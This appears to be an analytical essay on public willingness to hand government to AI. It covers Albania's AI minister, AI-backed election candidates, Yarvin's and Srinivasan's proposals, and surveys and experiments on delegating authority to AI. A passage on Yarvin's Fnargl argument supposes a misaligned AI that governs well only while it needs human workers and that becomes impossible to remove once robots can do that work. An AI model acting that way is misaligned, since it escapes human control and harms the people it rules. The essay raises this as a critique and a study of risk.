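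Rama also gave procurement figures that somewhat undercut the case for an AI minister. He said that 31% of tender procedures were negotiated directly without prior publication in 2012, but only 2.4% were last year. In 2025, 23% of contracts in Albania attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If the figures are right, Albania made this progress before the new AI system existed.

Such figures can miss corruption, however. A tender with three bidders looks competitive even if all three companies secretly belong to the same group. An AI that could compare the owners of thousands of companies might detect this more easily than an official. This is probably the best argument for Diella, but it only supports having an AI report suspicious bids to prosecutors, who can act on its reports without the AI being a minister.

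The government has also planned 83 AI assistants for individual members of parliament, the same as the number of seats Rama's Socialists hold. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, the assistants would record debates, brief members who missed them and suggest replies to opponents, and the target date is the end of 2026. The assistants would also be advisers, although a member who read out whatever the assistant suggested would be delegating much of the job to it.

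### AI on the ballot

Albanians had no vote on Diella, but voters in three other places could choose a candidate who promised to govern with an AI or to let the AI govern instead.

In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with posters that showed a robot. He proposed using AI to analyse the city's budget and residents' petitions, and presented AI as fairer than human politicians. He came last of three candidates.

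The businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve" in Brighton Pavilion in Britain's July 2024 general election. Voters could talk at any hour to an AI version of him, which turned their suggestions into policies. Local people would then score the policies, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament according to their scores, so they, rather than the AI, would decide how he voted.

Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the August 2024 primary. He promised to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make every decision while he did only what required a human, such as signing documents. Miller said he got the idea after the city refused him public records that he believed he was legally entitled to. His story is close to what the substitution hypothesis describes, since a bad experience with officials led him to want a machine instead.

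| Election | AI | Votes | Share | Who would have held the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, 2018 | Unnamed | 4,013 | About 9% | Michihito Matsuda |
| Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve | 179 | 0.3% | Steve Endacott |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, 2024 (primary) | VIC | 327 | About 3% | Victor Miller |

In all three elections, the legal candidate was a man who could have ignored the AI once in office. Wyoming's secretary of state objected to VIC because only a qualified voter can run for office, but Miller was one. Only his word bound him to follow VIC. Even under his plan, he would therefore have had a legal veto, since no decision could take effect until he signed it.

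OpenAI, as well as Miller, could have stopped VIC, because the chatbot ran on the company's technology. In June 2024 OpenAI took action against VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If Miller had won and kept his promise, a company in California could have changed or withdrawn the system that made Cheyenne's decisions without asking the city's residents.

Other projects never reached the ballot or never put an AI up for office. Artists and technologists founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. They trained the chatbot on the programmes of fringe parties and hoped to represent the many Danes who don't vote. Humans would have held any seats the party won, but it fell far short of the about 20,000 signatures it needed to enter that year's general election.

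In Belarus, exiled opponents of Alexander Lukashenko presented an AI candidate called Yas Gaspadar before the parliamentary election of February 2024. They were protesting an election in which real opponents risked prison, and the candidate's main advantage was that it could not be arrested. In Albania, the opposition worried that Diella, the country's AI minister, could not be arrested either.

The more recent cases also leave humans in office. The Japanese party Path to Rebirth failed to win a seat in the summer of 2025 and announced that September that an AI would lead it. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became its nominal leader. Leading a party carries no public power unless the party wins office. In Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, an avatar called Gaitana campaigned for seats reserved for Indigenous people. Human candidates stood for the seats and promised to follow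 the decisions that people reached on Gaitana's platform.

### Why votes and surveys differ so much

In the 2021 European survey, 31% of Britons supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Three years later, AI Steve won 0.3% of the vote in Brighton Pavilion. VIC won about 3% in Cheyenne. In a 2025 Rasmussen Reports poll, 41% of young likely voters said they would give an AI control of most policy. These elections can't show that support for rule by AI disappears when people have to vote.

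Unknown independents rarely do well in British general elections, with or without an AI. A Brighton voter who liked the idea of AI in parliament might still have cared more about whether the Greens or Labour won the seat. She might also have disliked Endacott or noticed that he would be the one voting in parliament. She could have supported AI in a survey without giving up her only vote.

Suppose *s* is the share of voters who support AI in parliament, *r* is the share of those supporters who see this candidate as a real example of it, and *p* is the share of that group who would abandon their usual party for it. Ignoring everyone else, the candidate's vote share is:

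*v = s × r × p*

If *s* is 31% and *r* and *p* are each 10%, the candidate wins 0.31%. If *s* is 3% and *r* and *p* are each a third, the candidate wins 0.33%. The Brighton result is compatible with either level of support, so it neither confirms nor refutes the survey.

Votes can also overstate support. Some people vote for a strange candidate as a joke or a protest, and all three campaigns got far more publicity than an ordinary independent would. Matsuda's 9% was the highest result, but he had only two opponents, so anyone who disliked both had nobody else to vote for.

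No election has had two similar unknown candidates with the same programme, only one of whom promised to obey a machine, so the effect of the AI cannot be isolated. The closest comparison is with Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer who used AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions and to answer their questions, but made the decisions himself. He won about 155,000 votes, or 2.3%, in the election for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, and a year later his new party, Team Mirai, won a seat in the upper house of parliament. The surveys suggest that people prefer AI that assists to AI that decides, which may be why Anno did better than Endacott. He was also a published novelist with a well-organised campaign, which probably helped.

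## Proposals to replace democracy with a chief executive or a network state

The AI candidates in Tama, Brighton and Cheyenne ran for election, and if they had won, voters could have removed them at the next one. Other people want to abolish elected government or leave it. The two best-known proposals come from Americans who worked in the technology industry. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, wants shareholders to own each country and hire a chief executive to run it. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor, wants online communities to buy land and become countries. Neither proposal puts an AI in charge, but Yarvin's argument for an absolute ruler would apply equally to a machine or a person.

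### Who governs now

Yarvin started a blog in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Moldbug's *Unqualified Reservations*, an edited archive of the blog, says that many people credit him with founding neoreaction, a movement that draws on writers from before democracy to design what it considers secure and effective government. The archive also warns readers not to take everything he writes literally.

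Yarvin argued that American elections decide very little, and pointed out as evidence that 98% of members of Congress win re-election. In his account, the country is governed by unelected civil servants, professors, journalists and staff of charitable foundations. They need no leader or plot, because universities and newspapers reward people who agree with one another. They also shape what voters think, so elections can't be an independent check on them. He later called this network the Cathedral.

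That figure is weak evidence, because a congresswoman who changes her position whenever her district does will also keep winning, and her voters will have got what they wanted. Yarvin also wrote that the White House had little influence at home, but in 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of the Department of Education by about half. A critic in the journal boundary 2 says the purpose of Yarvin's chief executive is to keep progressives out of power, which would explain why the professions Yarvin names as the real rulers are mostly progressive.

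In January 2025, Yarvin told The New York Times that democracy is weak because policies such as mass immigration continue even though large majorities oppose them. People who share that complaint want the majority to get its way, so it gives them little reason to support taking away the majority's vote.

### A business that owns a country

In *Against political freedom*, Moldbug (2007) proposes an alternative to democracy called neocameralism, named after the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. He argues that a state should be "a business which owns a country". Investors would trade its shares, and each share would carry one vote and a fixed part of the profit. Shareholders would elect a board to hire and fire the managers, and residents would be customers with no vote.

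He expects the owners to govern well for the following reasons:

1. The owners want profit.
2. The state's income comes from a property tax, at a rate fixed by contract.
3. So the state can earn more only if property becomes more valuable.
4. People pay more to live where the streets are safe and the government keeps its promises.
5. So the owners will provide safe streets and keep their promises.

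Yarvin suggests valuing the property by letting each owner name a price. The owner pays tax on that price and has to sell to anyone who offers that amount. If the tax is 2% a year, someone who lists a $300,000 house at $200,000 saves $2,000 a year but could be forced to sell the house for $100,000 less than it is worth.

Residents would have no political freedom, which Yarvin defines as the freedom to do things to influence the government. They might get a comment box and an occasional survey. He thinks they would have more personal freedom than people in a democracy, including the freedom to say or publish anything, because no opinion could threaten the state.

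But property prices measure what people with money will pay. The state would be better off financially without an elderly tenant who costs it 3,000 dollars a year in services and whose flat brings in 1,000 in tax. It would also have a reason to care what people publish, because a news report of lead in the water supply would lower property prices and, with them, the state's share price.

The owners might not choose policies that most economists think make a country rich. In a comment on Econlib (2009), Yarvin predicted that a state run for profit would adopt mercantilism, the old policy of amassing gold and silver. He compared the hoard to a company's retained earnings, which shareholders may like but residents can't spend.

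### Fnargl, the alien who wants gold

The British philosopher Nick Land, another neoreactionary, asks in *The Dark Enlightenment* how anyone can stop a ruler from devouring society. Yarvin's answer is that a secure owner won't want to. He made the case in another blog post from 2007, about an alien called Fnargl who comes to rule the Earth. The story has four premises:

1. Fnargl wants gold and nothing else, and will leave with it after a thousand years.
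2. Nobody can hurt him.
3. He can kill anyone, anywhere, by snapping his fingers.
4. He has no other powers, so he needs people to get the gold for him.

Fnargl might begin by sending everyone to dig in the mines. But miners need food and shovels, and they would dig faster with excavators, which take engineers and factories to build. He soon realises that he will get more gold by letting people run a normal economy and taxing it, and that he can collect more as they get richer. He therefore wants fair courts, predictable taxes and clear rules about when he will kill someone, because people work better when they don't fear sudden death. He can also allow a free press, since no newspaper can harm him.

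The argument is clever, and for this particular alien it mostly works. But it depends on Fnargl having no better way to get gold than through prosperous people. Let *Y* be what a free population produces in a year, *t* the largest share of it that he can tax, and *M* what he could get by using the same land and people in some other way. He governs well only if:

*tY > M*

Suppose a chief executive can tax 40% of the 100 units his population produces. If forcing people to work in slave mines would yield only 10 units, he leaves them free and collects 40. If he then acquires machines that would yield 60 from the same land, the people living there keep him from collecting more, even though his character and aim haven't changed.

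King Leopold II of Belgium came close to testing the idea that a ruler who owns a country and wants a profit will help its people prosper. From 1885 to 1908 he ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession and wanted its ivory and rubber. The rubber vines grew wild, so his profit didn't depend on educated workers or thriving towns. His agents took hostages and killed villagers to make the others gather rubber, and historians' estimates of the deaths run into the millions.

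Yarvin could reply that Leopold, unlike Fnargl, might lose his country at any time, and in the end he did. Security does matter to a ruler who can either tax 40 units every year or seize 300 at once and ruin the economy. If he has a 5% chance of losing power each year, he can expect to collect 800 units in tax before he falls, so he gains more by taxing. If the chance is 20%, he can expect only 200, so he gains more by seizing everything now. Yarvin similarly explains the violence of twentieth-century dictators by saying that they had rivals everywhere and took what they could before losing power. By the same reasoning, Fnargl has an incentive to take everything he can from the planet near the end of his thousand years.

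Security doesn't help if the ruler wants something else. If Fnargl had come for peace and quiet, he would have killed everyone on the first day. A misaligned AI could become dangerous more slowly. If it wanted as much computing power as possible, it would at first need people to build power stations and chip factories, and it might govern them very well. Once robots could do that work, *M* would exceed *tY*. By then, nobody could remove an AI as secure as Yarvin wants a ruler to be.

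### Who holds the keys

An ordinary company's board can call the police if a chief executive it has dismissed refuses to leave, but a sovereign company has no police above it. *checked power* (2016), a post on a blog sympathetic to neoreaction, argues that shareholders could enforce their votes only with Yarvin's proposed technical scheme for controlling weapons.

*Moldbug Sold Out*, a May 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a scheme in which every government weapon, down to small arms, would need a code to fire. If part of the army rebelled, only the loyal soldiers' weapons would work, so even a small loyal force would win. The state could also divide a code among the directors, so that a ruler could use the weapons only with the approval of, say, any five of the nine.

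Cryptography can make orders hard to forge, but it can't stop rebels from buying rifles abroad or kidnapping five directors, or managers from hiding profits in accounts they write themselves. The board also can't remove a chief executive who controls the codes. If the board controls them instead, the directors are king by Yarvin's own rule. In arguing that a king's authority must be absolute, he wrote, "If someone appoints him, that man is King." The directors can also fall out with one another like any other politicians.

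Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, drew the opposite lesson from history in *microkernel government* (2007), which argues that oppression and war have been most likely where a single sovereign held both police powers and the power to tax. Yarvin thinks that people who share power will fight over it, but Szabo would rather separate the powers so that nobody can gain all of them.

Yarvin's other safeguard is competition. In *Patchwork*, Moldbug (2008) imagines a world of many small states run as companies. Residents who disliked one could move to another, so a badly run state would lose its customers.

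### A country that starts online

Srinivasan's 2022 book *The Network State* introduced the idea of a network state, an online community that can act together, raises money from its members to buy land around the world and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. His proposal relies from the beginning on people's freedom to move, since everyone living in one of these countries would first have chosen to join it.

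It would develop in stages:

1. A "startup society" forms online around a shared belief. The example in *Summary of The Network State* is a group that wants to live without sugar. It writes its own rules and issues a cryptocurrency.
2. The members buy or rent places where they can live together. Srinivasan's *Summary* allows for anything from a single apartment to a whole community. The places form an archipelago, which members connect through the internet.
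3. When the population and economy are as large as those of some existing countries, the community asks those countries, and in the end the United Nations, to recognise it.

Srinivasan's longer definition adds a recognised founder, a "consensual government" and a count of people, income and property on a blockchain (a shared digital record that is hard to alter). A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, would limit the government's powers. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book, compared its invented vocabulary to that of novelists who create an alternate universe (Kling, in *Balaji-land*).

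The last stage, recognition as a state, is the hardest. A group that buys a street in Berlin owns the houses, but German law still applies in them. To escape it, the group needs Germany to give up territory, which few governments do willingly. Smart contracts don't solve this problem, because they can move digital money but can't arrest a thief or stop a founder from changing the locks. Until the network state is recognized, members can ask a German court for help against their founder. Afterwards, they would depend on whatever courts the network state had set up.

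The Collective Intelligence Project's *We need network societies, not network states* (2024) comments that Srinivasan wants to be the John Locke of the digital age. Locke held that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government. In the eighteenth century, David Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. A network state has an advantage here because its first members would all have signed up, though their children and neighbours would not have.

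### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two things people can do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). Customers whose bakery starts selling stale bread usually go to another bakery, while citizens whose government lets the hospitals decline usually complain, protest or vote.

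Yarvin would deliberately trade citizens' say in government (voice) for the freedom to leave (exit). Srinivasan's position is less extreme, because a government by consent could hold votes, but he still thinks people should respond to a bad country by leaving it and starting another.

Hirschman showed that exit can make a failing service worse. In Nigeria in the 1960s, traders who were unhappy with the railways switched to lorries. The railways lost the customers who would have complained the most, and public money covered the losses, so the managers had little reason to improve. If a company-state let its schools decline, the parents who cared most might likewise leave first. A profitable state would be hurt more by the loss than a subsidised railway was, but only if those parents had paid it more than their children's schooling cost.

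The cost of moving also weakens exit as a check on the state. Suppose a family values life in its city at 50,000 dollars a year and life in the next-best city at 48,000. Moving would cost 20,000 dollars, or 2,000 a year over ten years. The state can then take up to 4,000 dollars more a year before the family leaves. The people least able to leave would get the worst terms. The state could take far more, for example, from a woman who looks after her mother, works in the local language and would have to sell her house after prices had fallen.

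A right to leave also does little for people who have nowhere to go. In a patchwork of states run for profit, each would seek skilled young workers and turn away the chronically ill. States could also agree not to compete for one another's residents, with no higher authority to forbid it.

A state could even refuse to let people leave. *Reading Moldbug* (2015), a blogger's summary of Yarvin's work, says that Yarvin raised this objection himself, though the blogger wished he had said more about it. Yarvin's general answer is that a state that breaks its promises frightens residents and investors, so its shares fall. That would deter a state that hoped to attract newcomers, but it would do much less to deter one that could earn more by trapping its existing residents.

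### Succession and the record of autocracies

Hereditary monarchies have had trouble with succession, as some of their admirers admit. *the leader as king leader as ceo* (2017), whose author defends absolute monarchy, compares one to a company in which the top job passes to the eldest son. In this company, an impatient son sometimes kills his father, and the rules let him keep the job. Yarvin proposes that a board choose professionals instead, which would help if the board could force an outgoing ruler to leave.

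He often cited Singapore and Dubai as partial models. A reader commenting on Econlib (2007) objected that both owed their success to extraordinary leaders and had yet to show that they could transfer real power. Singapore has since changed prime ministers peacefully, in 2024. However, Singapore holds elections, even though one party always wins, so its success doesn't show how a state without elections would fare.

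The political scientist Steven Taylor objects more broadly in Outside the Beltway that wise kings, who might govern better than a parliament, have been very rare, and that democracies do better than autocracies on average. Democracy may not be the cause, since prosperous countries may find it easier to stay democratic, but the difference still puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give up elections.

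Yarvin replies that the worst autocracies were related to democracy. Fascists and communists claimed to act for the people and organised mass parties, which the old kings did not do. He finds it hard to imagine the First World War in a world where the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs still ruled, and says that conscription was not one of the royal families' usual methods.

The historical evidence is against Yarvin's view. All three families reigned in 1914, and their governments helped start the First World War. Frederick the Great, whose philosophy gave neocameralism its name, filled much of his army with conscripted peasants. Yarvin argues that nationalism and partial democracy had corrupted Prussia by 1914, which has some merit. But if a government no longer counts as a monarchy once it does something terrible, no evidence could count against monarchy.

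### Influence in 2025 and 2026

Journalists often present neoreaction as the secret philosophy of powerful people, but some of the evidence shows only that these people had ties to Yarvin. Investors in his software company, or officials who went to the same parties as him, may not have wanted his form of government. An official naming him as a source for a policy is better evidence.

J. D. Vance mentioned Yarvin in a 2021 podcast, while running for the Senate, and then said that Donald Trump, if he returned to office, should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with "our people". Vance became vice president in January 2025, and the administration dismissed large numbers of civil servants that year. According to the headline of a May 2025 Washington Post article listed in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, Yarvin helped inspire DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, and now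 scorned it.

This influence covers one part of the programme, the attack on the civil service. The administration created no shareholders or weapon locks, and Trump won office in an election. In *Monarchism and fascism today*, Yarvin defines fascism as monarchy that depends on a popular support base to exist. Alexander argues that the early Yarvin feared Trump's kind of populism most, and that Yarvin dropped his own safeguards once his ideas came close to power.

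Srinivasan's movement also has well-connected supporters. The Week's *Network states* quotes a news site's complaint that politicians of both parties were embracing Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, although he openly discussed starting a new country. But politicians may court Armstrong for his money or his views on cryptocurrency without having any interest in founding countries.

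In 2023 Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. According to a March 2025 WIRED headline, also listed by China Heritage, "startup nation" groups said they were meeting Trump officials to push for such cities, with fewer regulations. This is the groups' own account, and such meetings wouldn't show that the administration had adopted their proposals. A freedom city would remain under the US Constitution, and Congress could change its rules.

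The nearest thing to a working model is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. It is a charter city, a new settlement that a country allows to make many of its own rules. An American company founded it under a 2013 law that allowed such zones, and gave it low taxes and its own business regulations and arbitration. Hondurans later elected a government that opposed the zones. Their congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024.

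The company responded with an international claim for about 10.8 billion dollars, nearly a third of what Honduras produces in a year. Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026, but a president can't cancel the court's ruling by himself. Voters and judges could both act against Próspera, so its authority was revocable. But revoking it may be extremely expensive, and the cost alone might make a poor country hesitate.

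### AI as ruler, and what the surveys measure

Yarvin's chief executive is a person. His plan includes robot armies, but they would obey whoever controlled the codes. Srinivasan's definition of a network state requires a recognised founder, and his smart contracts would apply fixed rules without AI. Land comes closer to the idea of rule by AI. He has written elsewhere that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process that will escape human control, but he is predicting the course of history and offers no plan for an AI government.

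A company-state could still adopt AI rule easily, because its board could hire an AI as chief executive. Shareholders could dismiss the AI but residents could not, much as with SKAI at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

Public distrust of parliaments is no evidence that people want these proposals. Many people who distrust parliament trust the police or the civil service, which Yarvin counts among the problems. People who approve of a strong leader haven't said that investors should choose one. The 41% of young American voters who would give an AI control of most policy weren't asked about shareholders, and people who think machines are free of self-interest might be especially likely to object to a government run for profit. To find out, a pollster would have to ask, "Should investors who own shares in your country choose its government, while residents have no vote?"

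Yarvin's original plan needed voters for one election. As Alexander describes it, Yarvin's followers were to stay out of politics and build an alternative university that always told the truth. It would grow into a shadow government that people gradually came to trust more than the real one. A candidate would then run for office on the single promise of handing power to the shadow government. After winning, he would revoke the Constitution and resign. The plan relies more on trust in a new institution than on anger at the old ones, and it requires a majority to choose, in a real election, to give up its vote permanently.

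## Saying yes in a survey and handing over authority

The fourth premise of the argument for deliberate support is that people who find AI acceptable would act to give it real authority. They would then have to obey its decisions, including the ones they hated. No electorate has voted on whether to hand its government to an AI permanently, so the evidence on whether people would do so comes from smaller choices.

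### A flawless boss

In 2021, 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), part of the same survey series, asked 3,010 adults in ten countries about giving AI authority over their own work and money. Given a choice between "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes" and a flawless AI boss, 90.3% chose the human, including at least 84% in every country. When asked whether they would let an AI manage their personal finances, 81.2% said no.

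Supporters of rule by AI usually have to prove that it would decide better than people. This was a premise of the question about the boss, yet nine in ten people still turned the AI down. The 9.7% who accepted may be an overestimate. If 15% of respondents answered carelessly and half of those picked the AI, careless answers would account for 7.5 of the 9.7 percentage points. Fewer than 3% of the careful respondents would then have wanted an AI boss.

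These results don't show that Europeans changed their minds about AI in parliament, because the questions asked about replacing different people. Many people distrust politicians but get on well enough with their manager. The 2021 question also didn't ask about replacing every politician. In *Could AI replace politicians?*, Lechterman, a philosopher at the university, describes the result as a majority wanting "at least some" politicians replaced.

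A boss's authority is also more personal. An algorithm with a few seats in parliament might slightly change a worker's taxes, but an AI boss would decide whether she can leave early for her daughter's school play. She might well prefer a human boss who makes mistakes but also has children.

The Dutch answers suggest that people are less willing to hand a decision to an AI when they have more to lose personally. Only 7.6% of Dutch respondents would let an AI manage their finances, the lowest share of the ten countries. A year earlier, 30.2% had said they would trust an AI app to vote for them. People have more to lose from a bad investment than from a badly cast vote, which hardly ever affects the voter. Still, the question on finances didn't offer a human adviser as the alternative, so some who said no may not want anyone else to manage their savings.

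An employee can resign and a saver can usually withdraw her money, so a job or a bank is easier to leave than a country. If people cared only about being able to leave, they should have been more willing to accept an AI boss than an AI in parliament. They evidently care about other things too, such as how directly the AI would affect them and how easily they can imagine it going wrong.

### How much authority people would grant

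People rate AI lower when it decides alone, even when they think little of the arrangement it would replace. In the 2019 experiment on the EU's annual budget, participants rated how much say citizens had in the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The existing arrangement, in which politicians decide, averaged only 1.9. Politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions scored about a quarter of a point lower than that, and an AI deciding alone scored about half a point lower.

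Two of the researchers later tested a more practical proposal. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read that an AI would propose the sites, using data that included local acceptance of wind power, while others read that a council of citizens would. Either way, the regional authority had to approve the sites.

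Participants thought the citizens' council gave people slightly more say than the AI version did. The researchers found no detectable difference in how fair participants thought the process was, how well they expected it to work or how satisfied they were with the decision. The small difference in say is surprising, because citizens had a role in the council but were only included in a dataset in the AI version. However, participants may not have seen the two versions as very different. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 with the AI and 3.2 without it.

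The survey took place in the summer of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted Germany's energy supply. Lünich and colleagues also had half of the participants read a statement by the economy minister, Robert Habeck, that described energy as a weapon, to test whether a security threat would make people more willing to accept AI, as some theories of emergency politics predict. Reading the statement had no significant effect. But many participants already saw the issue as a matter of national security without reading it, and officials kept the final decision in every version. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether an emergency could make people willing to let an AI decide alone.

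The same paper cites a German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. If the paper's own participants had similar views, most disliked the general idea but saw little wrong with a specific case in which an official signed off on the result. Surveys covering only the general idea could therefore underestimate how much AI involvement people will tolerate.

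Surveys can also measure authority by asking how much weight an AI should have. Haesevoets and co-authors did this and found that Britons would give an AI less weight than politicians. This is more informative than a yes or no, but "weight" can mean different things. If an AI with 30% of the weight proposes a roads budget of £100 million, politicians propose £50 million and the city takes a weighted average, the budget is £65 million. If the AI instead has 30% of the seats on a council and two rival parties have 35% each, the AI decides every vote on which the parties disagree.

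### What makes people feel that they have lost control

For their British experiment on taxes, welfare and bail, Wuttke and colleagues wrote three versions that added a risk to the benefits of government AI:

- **Dependency.** The state has laid off so many experts that it could hardly go back to human decisions.
- **Contestability.** People have little chance of getting a human to correct a wrong decision.
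- **Assessability.** Nobody outside the company that made the AI knows how it decides, and even the officials who use it aren't sure.

The table shows how strongly participants felt a loss of control after reading each version, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 |
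| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 |

After reading about dependency, 81.6% of participants scored above the midpoint of the scale. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk, depending on which one, wanted the state to use less AI. These versions also mentioned faster tax refunds and lower costs, but those benefits did not make up for the risks.

Dependency is the closest of the three to permanent rule, because people can't easily take the decision back. But the version about taxes also described mass layoffs, errors that nobody could explain in self-employed people's tax returns, and the possibility that someone might manipulate the system. Any of these could have made participants uneasy. The three scores are also almost identical, so people may have reacted to bad news about AI in general, without paying much attention to the kind.

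No version described a human organisation with the same faults. One could have described a government that handed tax assessment to a private contractor and then lost the staff who knew how to check the contractor's work. If participants had felt just as powerless after reading that version, their main objection would have been to dependence on anyone, rather than to AI.

### Choosing with money at stake

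Research on attitudes to AI relies mostly on what people say. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% used surveys and another 12.4% used experiments within surveys.

In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants chose who would decide about their own money. They first earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros against the clock) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). Each token was worth between 1 and 6 cents, so the most anyone could earn was between 4 and 24 euros. Participants didn't know the rate beforehand.

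The researchers then put participants in pairs and showed them each other's earnings. Each person chose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute the money between them. If the two disagreed, each person's choice was equally likely to be used. Each choice therefore had a one in two chance of determining who decided, whereas a single vote in a national election almost never changes the result.

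The human was a stranger with nothing to gain. The algorithm was trained on decisions people made in an earlier study, and it could produce a split that matched no recognised principle of fairness. In some versions, participants' taste in paintings gave the human a possible reason to favour one participant.

More than 64% of participants chose the algorithm. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer a human unless the human might be biased, but most chose the algorithm either way, so its impartiality doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Participants' ideas of fairness and attitudes to risk didn't explain the choice either. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they hoped a human would think they deserved to keep the money.

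Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever the split. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) reports that they accepted any split based on a principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, but reacted very badly to splits based on none. People who choose an AI beforehand may therefore be unhappy with its decisions afterwards. A government AI whose decisions looked arbitrary could lose support soon after being put in charge.

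The experiment is better evidence for the fourth premise than a survey, because the choice had consequences. It also shows that people don't always become more cautious when something is at stake. But participants gave up very little by choosing the algorithm. An outsider would have decided either way, so they didn't lose a vote or any say in the result. The algorithm's decision was final, but it applied to one small sum, and the algorithm had no further power over them.

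The human alternative was also weak, because participants had no chance to charm the stranger. The imaginary job applicants studied by Claudy and colleagues, by contrast, hoped to charm a manager. A member of parliament who meets constituents every week might do better against an algorithm than the stranger did.

### Obeying without agreeing

People can also obey an authority they would never have endorsed. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man in another room what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When he described the experiment to other people, they all said they would refuse at some point. But in the best-known version of the experiment, about two thirds of the volunteers continued to the highest voltage.

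A few experiments have tested whether people obey robots. At the University of Manitoba, Derek Cormier and his colleagues had either a small robot or a human tell people to keep renaming computer files by hand, long after the task became tedious. Most people obeyed the human until the end, but fewer than half obeyed the robot for that long. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and his colleagues set off a fire alarm and filled a corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot meant to guide them out, although half of them had just seen it guide people badly.

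None of these participants had said that robots should be in charge. They obeyed the robot briefly in a university building and may have assumed that someone responsible had tested it. Citizens might make the same assumption about software in a tax office.

Governments, meanwhile, are expanding the use of such software without asking each person it affects. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, writes that they increasingly use algorithmic systems to help make public decisions or delegate decisions to them, including on welfare benefits and asylum. In a hypothetical future described in the contestability version of the British experiment, a human officially signs every tax assessment, but so few officials remain that they approve most assessments without checking. The AI also handles the first objection, and only a lawsuit guarantees that a human will look at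 the case.

If a tax assessment is £300 too high and suing over it costs £500, most people will pay the tax. The tax office's records would then show few lawsuits, and a minister could cite this as a sign that the public was satisfied.

Wuttke and colleagues call one version of this process "failure by success". An AI speeds up refunds, so people trust the government more and have little reason to object when the government automates further. By the time they notice that the state can't do without the AI, the people who could have replaced it have left. This is a prediction, since the experiment measured reactions to short texts and didn't follow anyone over time. But AI rule that came about this way would not need the fourth premise, because nobody would have had to choose to be ruled by AI.

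Surveys can therefore overstate people's willingness to accept rule by AI, when respondents casually approve of something they would refuse if it were real. They can also understate it, when people who say no would still go along with an AI already in charge.

### How long a bad decision lasts

The studies also leave out whether people could take the authority back, which should matter a great deal to anyone who is unsure about AI. Votes for AI candidates don't show whether people would give an AI authority they couldn't take back, because voters could have removed the winner at the next election.

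Suppose a voter thinks about the next 40 years. A good AI government would make her life better than politicians would by 1 unit a year, and a bad one would make it worse by 4 units a year. She believes that the AI will be good with probability *p*. If people need *d* years to notice a bad AI and replace it with politicians, she gains on average from saying yes when:

*40p > 4d(1 − p)*

The table shows how confident she has to be.

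| Years that a bad AI stays in power (*d*) | Confidence needed to say yes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 40 | 80% |

A voter who is 50% confident should accept the AI if people can remove it within two years and reject it if they can't remove it for twenty. If a survey question doesn't mention removal, her answer depends on what she assumes about it. Two people with identical views could give opposite answers, and a pollster could mistake support for a trial period for support for permanent rule.

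The middle row shows the effect of dependency. The law might let parliament dismiss the AI at any time, but if training enough officials to replace it took twenty years, the voter would need almost as much confidence in the AI as they would for permanent rule. A survey would have to describe how removal would work in practice as well as in law.

### A study of the power to take it back

Researchers could measure the effect of revocability by extending the experiment on redistributing earnings. Participants would earn money over twenty rounds in groups of five, and each group would normally divide its earnings by majority vote. Before the first round, every member would say privately whether to hand this power to an outside decision-maker. A computer would then carry out one randomly chosen member's answer, which would give everyone a reason to answer honestly. Unlike in the original experiment,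 participants would be giving up a vote.

The outsider would be an AI for half of the groups and a person for the other half. In half of each set, the group could take the power back by majority vote after any round. In the rest, the decision would last until the end. The shares of participants willing to hand over power might look like this:

| Outside decision-maker | Group can take the power back | Group can't take it back |
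|---|---|---|
| AI | 55% | 20% |
| Person | 50% | 30% |

In these invented results, making the decision permanent lowers support for the AI by 35 points and for the person by 20. About 20 points of the AI's drop would therefore reflect a dislike of permanent rule by anyone, and the other 15 would be specific to AI. The researchers would need about 300 participants for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point difference.

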